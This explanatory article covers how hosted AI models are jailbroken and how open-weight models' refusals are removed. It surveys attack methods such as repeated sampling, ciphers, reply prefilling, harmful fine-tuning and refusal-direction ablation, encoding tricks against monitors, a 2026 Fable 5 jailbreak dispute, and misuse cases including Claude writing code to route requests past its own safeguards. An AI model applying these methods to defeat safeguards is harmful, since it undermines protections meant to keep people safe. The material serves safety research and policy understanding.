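# Jailbreaking hosted AI models and removing safeguards from downloadable ones

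## What are a model's built-in safeguards, and what counts as a jailbreak?

A large language model is a computer program that answers text with text. Most companies that release one also train it to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud. Jailbreaking means getting the model to help anyway, usually by wording the request in a way that its training did not cover. When a company publishes the model as a file for anyone to download, people can also get around the refusals by altering the file. This is often called jailbreaking too, although a defence against clever wording does little to stop someone from altering the file.

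### Where refusals come from

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to text. In pre-training, the main stage of training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments launched at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The resulting model can continue a text about chemistry or network security because it has seen many such texts, but developers have not yet trained it to behave like an assistant.

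Developers build safeguards into a model during post-training. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and reward it for outputs that human raters like. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It usually includes some adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and then train it to handle those attacks properly.

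Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that a model acquires most of its core knowledge in pre-training, and that developers find it hard to remove that knowledge later. Refusal training comes after pre-training, so it mainly shapes whether a model answers. A model that declines to explain how to make a certain toxin may still have the explanation in its weights. Developers can target the knowledge itself by leaving hazardous material out of the training data (data filtering) or by trying to remove what the model has already learned (unlearning), but users normally encounter refusals.

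### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Refusal training is a built-in safeguard because it changes the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe such protections as "baked into the model parameters". External safeguards operate outside the weights, in the system built around the model. ChatGPT is such a system, combining several models with a chat page and content processing, whereas GPT-5 is a model. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Staff or software can also monitor conversations for signs of misuse, and the company can close a user's account.

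External safeguards only work if somebody runs them, and this is where the manner of release comes in. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, by way of a chat page or a programming interface, and never get hold of the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are of this kind. (Many people call them "open source", which is a stricter label: their developers usually keep the training data and training code to themselves, and some attach restrictive licences.)

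Some models fall between purely hosted and downloadable. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that customers could fine-tune through the company's interface. Researchers have also used such interfaces to get around safeguards, as Casper and colleagues note, but the fine-tuning ran on the provider's machines.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes several advantages of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run the model privately, without sending data back to the developer, and can adapt it to their own tasks. They can also build on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it, but this means the provider cannot repair it either.

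### One request in two settings

Take a person who wants help setting up a phishing website, a fake page that collects other people's passwords.

With a hosted model, this person typically first opens an account and accepts the provider's terms of use. An input filter may then block the request. If it gets through, the model may refuse because of its training. If the model answers, an output filter may still block the text. Even if the answer reaches the screen, the provider may have a record of the exchange and can ban the account or fix the fault. Not every provider runs all of these protections, and Bengio and colleagues warn that determined attackers can defeat filters too. Still, the person has to get past several protections on a machine they don't own.

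If the same person downloads an open-weight model, they can use it without an account or a log. The developer may have published a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. The refusal training remains, and the person can try to get past it by rewording the request or simply repeating it. When AISI tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this with a few repeat attempts. The person can also retrain the model to stop refusing. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

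A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but they apply only to people using that company's service. When people run a downloaded copy themselves, the model's built-in safeguards are the only protection, so it matters how well refusal training works against an attacker who has the model file.

### Jailbreaks, tampering and an older use of the word

In the strict sense, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. It does not change the model's weights. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, for instance by putting it in a cipher or in a language that was rare in the training data, and others spread it over several innocent-looking questions. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings so that its safeguards fail or it gains harmful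 abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.

Specialists mostly distinguish jailbreaking from fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, lists them as separate ways past built-in safeguards, and the glossary of Bengio and colleagues uses "jailbreaking" only for prompts. (The same glossary defines "tampering" as secret interference with a system while its developers are building it.) In everyday usage, people often call both prompting past safeguards and fine-tuning them away "jailbreaking".

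The looser usage is closer to the word's origin. Within days of the first iPhone's release in 2007, programmers released a tool that lifted Apple's restrictions on it, and owners began installing software that Apple had not approved. A US copyright rule in the Federal Register (2010) gave "jailbreaking" as the colloquial name for getting round a smartphone's block on outside applications, and exempted the practice from a ban on breaking digital locks. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2012) used the same word for game consoles, though the Office recommended an exemption only for phones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that had asked for the phone exemption, pointed out that a jailbreaker has by definition already bought an authorised copy of Apple's firmware, the software that runs the phone.

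Vendors responded to jailbreaks with software updates. In February 2013, people downloaded one iPhone jailbreak more than seven million times in four days, and in March Apple released an update that fixed four of the six flaws it used. Owners who wanted to keep their phones jailbroken often had to stay on the old version.

Phone jailbreakers altered the software on a device they had in their possession, and the vendor could fix the flaw in the next version. Jailbreaking a hosted model leaves the model itself unchanged, and when the provider makes a fix, it reaches every user at once. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can alter any part of it. The developer can publish a fixed version but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

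### How to read an attack success rate

Security engineers start from a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can access and do, and what counts as failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides the threat model for jailbreaks into three parts: the criteria for a successful attack, the range of harmful goals attackers might have, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and information. Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack.

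Such a rate means little unless we know the attacker's resources, especially the number of tries. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1% and K is 392, that chance is 98%.

The number 392 comes from a real case. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. But they generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and scored the most promising one, while they generated only one answer with the rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They also put 160 undisguised requests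 to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best one reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little evidence of much advantage for the elaborate methods.

The number of tries an attacker gets also depends on whether the model is hosted or downloaded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left hosted models out of its experiments partly because sending harmful requests frequently got accounts suspended. Someone who runs the weights at home has no account to suspend and can repeat a request as many times as their hardware allows.

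The test requests also need checking, because some don't clearly ask for anything prohibited. The 160 just mentioned included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity.

Then there is the judge, which decides whether an answer counts as harmful. It is nearly always another model, because people are too slow and expensive for thousands of answers. Suppose that a model's true success rate is α. The judge catches some share of the harmful answers (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some share of the harmless ones (its false positive rate, FPR). On average the reported rate will be

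TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly can still make one model look safer than another when both give harmful answers half the time. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the reported rate of harmful answers is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second model, the reported rate is 46%.

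Judges differ by much more than this. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 answers that people had labelled. A classifier built for the job caught 97% of the harmful answers, and three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%. Gao's figures imply that people judged about 45% of the answers harmful, the classifier about 53%, and the weakest general-purpose model about 3%. The general-purpose models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger ones may well do better.

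Schwinn and colleagues checked 6,642 answers by hand and found that specialised judges also did only slightly better than chance on models under attack. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. But reported success rates are based on flagged answers, and in one of their comparisons the attack with the highest rate dropped to the lowest once they corrected for false alarms. Their human labellers scored whether the model had gone along with the request, not whether its instructions would work, so a high success rate can include a lot of useless advice.

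These jailbreak success rates also don't predict how well a model's safeguards will withstand tampering. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their analysis to prompting attacks and say that attacks using the weights need a different setup. A model that complies with 3% of jailbreak attempts may comply with nearly every harmful request after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

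## What can a provider do when a hosted model is jailbroken?

When a jailbreak gets past a hosted model's refusals, the provider still has its external safeguards, and it can repair the model or switch it off. One example is Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic has described the model's protections in detail, and three days after the launch a government order led the company to switch it off.

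### Refusals, filters and a weaker model

Refusal training is the first protection an attacker encounters. After an AI researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue after it had refused, a known weakness of nearly all large language models. The spokesperson said the company's strongest protections run separately from the model, so getting past its refusals does not disable them.

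Those protections are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that filter the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic equipped Fable 5 with classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. The hacking classifiers should block ransomware and other plainly criminal work. They should also block requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), even though security professionals regularly write them with the system owner's permission. They should allow debugging and secure coding.

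Anthropic does not consider some work very worrying, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but it blocks a large fraction of this work anyway as a "safety margin". Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier already stops many harmless requests, such a jailbreak will probably give the attacker only harmless answers.

When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it and the user gets a notice. At launch the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker can try to jailbreak the substitute too, but will get no more than that model can do. The switch also bothers users less than a refusal would when the classifier raises a false alarm, so the provider can set the classifier to block a broader range of requests.

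Classifiers can also fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that an attacker may be able to converse with the main model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

### Monitoring, bans and identity checks

A classifier may also miss a harmful project if each request looks harmless by itself. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to look for attacks spread across many requests.

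Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes a similar project on the company's other models. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the software's purpose and splitting the work so that no single session revealed it. The safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation and banned its accounts. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that works without Claude, so the ban could not stop the group from using it.

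Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*. The total covers every kind of violation, so it is a poor measure of dangerous misuse. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. Bans also depend on knowing who is using an account. For example, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks.

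Identity checks can help here, but Anthropic mainly uses them to give vetted people more access. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at launch it went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Security workers can apply for adjusted access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists have a similar programme. Vetting suits requests such as exploit writing, where the text alone does not show whether the person has permission. Keeping people out is harder. Anthropic does not offer its service in some countries, but several users in the September report got round this by routing traffic through servers in the United States.

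### How hard are the best safeguards to break?

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how many hours its expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. The testers also want the jailbroken model's answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. Testers broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took them more than 7 hours, and they had to invent a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, but its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried.

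Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work (Davies, 2025), gave jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that more capable models were hardly any better at resisting attacks, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into defences.

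Anthropic ran a bug bounty for Fable 5, which paid outsiders for finding flaws. Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner also sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and combined with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

Anthropic also ran a more persistent attack, in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards stopped it. Fable 5 resisted this attack better than the company's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple. For more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic says only that it has seen no successful jailbreaks. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent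 completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four companies' hosted models against the same attacks. It broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

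*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 for one that worked in every domain and $24 for one that worked for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

Those figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. $14,000 is still a large improvement on $58, but it is not much money for a government or a criminal gang. An attacker who only needs what a less protected model can do will use that model instead.

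### The cost in harmless requests

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. It did not say how many of those sessions were harmless, but probably most were, because attackers are rare. If one session in a thousand were malicious and 5% triggered a classifier, at least 98% of those that triggered one would be harmless.

The safeguards hindered some users much more than others. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, which got in the way of people asking about symptoms or lab results. It thought the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, and in Anthropic's tests the new version switched biology questions to a weaker model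 about 85% less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so by the company's own account Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### The suspension of June 2026

The order of 12 June followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

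Accounts of what happened next differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a "last resort" after hours of begging.

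The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

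Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter. Semafor's sources also said a China-linked group was suspected of having already accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when it discussed the jailbreak with the company.

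Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, called the jailbreak narrow. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and it had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

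Sacks argued that a way past Fable 5's safeguards was almost certainly serious, because they were all that separated a consumer product from Mythos, which he described as a cyberweapon. He judged the jailbreak by the abilities the safeguards were meant to block, while Anthropic judged it by what Amazon had obtained from the model. A bypass that yields nothing dangerous may still be a sign that worse ones exist. But if any bypass were grounds for a recall, hardly any hosted model could stay online, because AISI has broken every system it tested.

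The public evidence on what the Amazon method itself could do favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company's defence also leaves out that its own rules require the classifiers to block the automatic writing of exploits. The safeguard therefore did fail in that one case, even if weaker models could have written the same code.

The government's later testimony leaves the reason for the order unclear. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily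 strong. If both statements are right, officials may have been more worried about what the model could do than about the particular jailbreak.

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with Anthropic had produced "significant progress". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

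Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

It is unclear whether the government had this power. The Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions to that effect, and a bill in Congress that would grant the authority. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order. Still, a single letter cut off every user within hours, because they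 all reached the model through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

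The level depends on four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise if, for example, the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak could combine with others. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

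Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored high on capability gain, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. Amazon's finding would presumably score at or near the bottom of the scale for the same reason, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

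This makes the severity of a jailbreak depend on what other models can do, including open-weight ones. If a freely available model catches up with a hosted one, a jailbreak of the hosted model scores lower because it gives an attacker less new capability, even though the jailbroken model can do as much damage as before. That is a reasonable way to decide how urgently one company should respond, but it does not measure the total danger from all models. Anthropic, which drafted the scale just after defending its own model against a charge of being unsafe, also has an interest in how jailbreaks are scored.

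### Biological research that got through

In the September report, Anthropic also described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. The work could also have served medicine or basic research, and Anthropic did not claim that the researchers meant harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application made the research appear civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that supplied Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record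 of the content, but its developers also used Claude through other accounts to build the platform, where they mentioned their academic customers.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models instead of Claude. They had presented this change as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

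A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

In another case, the classifiers did not block anything at all when a customer of an unauthorised reseller had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxy servers that it had already linked to a banned group of accounts.

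The remaining two cases involved toxins. The biology classifier let most of that work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned these users for reaching Claude from unsupported countries. It concluded that no classifier can distinguish good intentions from bad ones in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

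These are the cases Anthropic found, and nobody knows how many it missed. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it counted roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five biology cases involved Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That is only weak evidence that the newer safeguards work, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

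### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

When a provider lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a separate version of the model on them. This gives the customer some of the power that comes with having the weights. In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI reported that they could use commercial fine-tuning services to make leading hosted models comply with harmful requests.

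The provider still has more control than it would over a downloaded model. It can screen the examples before training, though a set may do harm even when each example looks innocent. It can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, and delete it later if something goes wrong. It can also keep its classifiers running on every request and answer, because fine-tuning the main model does not change them.

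## Why can refusal training be undone by whoever holds the weights?

People who fine-tune a downloaded model on their own machines face none of a provider's checks. They also don't have to teach the model what it was refusing to share, because refusal training leaves most of that knowledge in place.

### Refusing is different from not knowing

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse questions on a harmless topic, geography. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Proud and Fram then had a weaker model suggest answers and asked the refusing copies to judge each one, yes or no. When the correct place was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model, so they had evidently kept most of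 the facts they refused to give. An outsider would still have gained little from this method, because the weaker model's most common guess did about as well across all 159 questions.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a similar split on a test of hazardous knowledge, where models refuse less if they have to answer with a multiple-choice letter.

### A password check on the user's own computer

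Suppose a program asks for a password before it opens one of its features. If the program runs on a company's server, a user without the password can't use that feature. If it runs on the user's own computer, the check is a few instructions in a file that the user controls, and a programmer can edit the file to skip them. The feature then works normally because its code was already in the file.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can undo any protection that the developer ships with it. They can switch off an external filter or leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) modified Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The modified model complied with 4% of harmful requests when given Meta's default system prompt, which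 contains safety guidelines, and 63% without it.

Unlike a program that checks a password, a model has no single line of code that decides whether to refuse. It consists of billions of numbers, and the ones that produce refusals also help to produce everything else. One might therefore expect that removing the refusals would ruin the rest.

Refusals are also less reliable than a password check, which doesn't depend on how politely the user asks and doesn't weaken when the user adapts the program for an unrelated purpose. Refusal training doesn't encrypt anything, whereas a program can use the password to encrypt its data, so that someone who skips the check finds only scrambled text.

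### Ten examples are enough

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a little training can undo refusals. They fine-tuned two then-current models, OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and counted the answers that an automated judge gave the highest score for harmfulness.

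Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples raised Llama 2's share from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to 80%. The ten-example run on OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents. The models' developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make them safe.

Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 other requests, so the models must already have had the relevant knowledge or been able to work the answers out, and the training only got them to respond. A second set of ten examples is stronger evidence of this, because it contained no harmful content. After training on it, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave top-scoring harmful answers to 87% of requests, and Llama 2 to as many as 72%.

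Both models are now old. OpenAI heard about the results before publication and may have changed its service since. Later research has mostly tried to explain why so little training has such a large effect.

### What refusals depend on inside a model

While a model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers use the word "direction" for a pattern in which these numbers change together. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in each model depended on a single direction. Removing it made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had been refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

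This form of tampering needs no examples of harmful answers, so any harmful information the altered models produced must have come from their own weights. Altering a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing. On tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, the largest altered model in each family stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its original score. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

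Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger models. They also could not say whether the direction represented refusal or another concept, such as "harm" or "danger".

Later research found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and found that each type had its own direction. Strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model phrased its refusals. After the safety-related direction was removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of unclear or impossible requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model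 safety across languages, describes 2025 work that found families of directions, any of which can control refusal.

So refusal is more complicated inside the model than Arditi and colleagues' title suggests, but this has not made it much harder to remove. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) cut the refusal rate of a 320-billion-parameter open-weight model by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests and detected no loss of ability. The model still refused some requests about violence, sexual content and hate.

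Refusals can be removed this cleanly perhaps because developers add them late in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared internal patterns before and after post-training in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes snapshots from different stages of training. The comparison used a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The patterns that represent moral content scored about 0.76, so post-training shifted them but left them recognisable. The refusal direction scored only 0.155 against its nearest counterpart in the earlier model, which suggests that post-training built it almost from scratch.

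Removing that direction took OLMo-3's refusals from 25% of test requests to none. The model performed about as well as before on moral judgements, but these no longer affected whether it answered. The pattern may not hold for every model, as refusal in a Llama model drew on a broader range of moral content.

### The first words of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found another weakness when they compared chat models with the versions that had not yet had safety training. The two differed mostly in the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of their replies to harmful requests. After that, the chat models continued a harmful text in much the same way as the earlier versions.

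Before refusal training, a Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 69% of requests. When its replies were made to start with a stock phrase of refusal, that share fell to 2% with the most effective phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually don't go on to help. Refusal training can therefore teach a model little more than to start its replies with a refusal.

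Conversely, when a chat model's reply began with several words of a harmful answer, the model continued it in more than half of cases. Human trainers rarely write examples that start to help and then stop, so the model gets little training in stopping partway.

This helps explain why so few examples can undo the training. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of its responses most, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

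Some newer training methods suppress harmful text well past the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one that suppressed it about three times as strongly as a standard method across the whole reply. This made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the answer. Resisting someone who retrains the weights is a different problem, which other defences try to solve directly.

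### Losing refusals by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. With one collection, the share of answers given the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it.

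Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the first idea on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. One version answered 92%, up from 24% for the original model.

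Training on collections of general instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. But mathematics problems did weaken one model's refusals, by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random starting point could change the result by as much as 26 points. A company that adapts a model therefore cannot tell from the training data alone whether refusals will weaken, and has to test the model again.

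Cao and colleagues then checked whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. For each original model, they built a simple classifier that tells the two kinds of request apart from the model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the activity at the end of the user's request, the classifiers still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, even those that answered nearly everything.

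The change came slightly later, at the last point before the model starts its reply. There the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Such a classifier can detect information that the model itself may not use. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these models had lost their knowledge of what is harmful.

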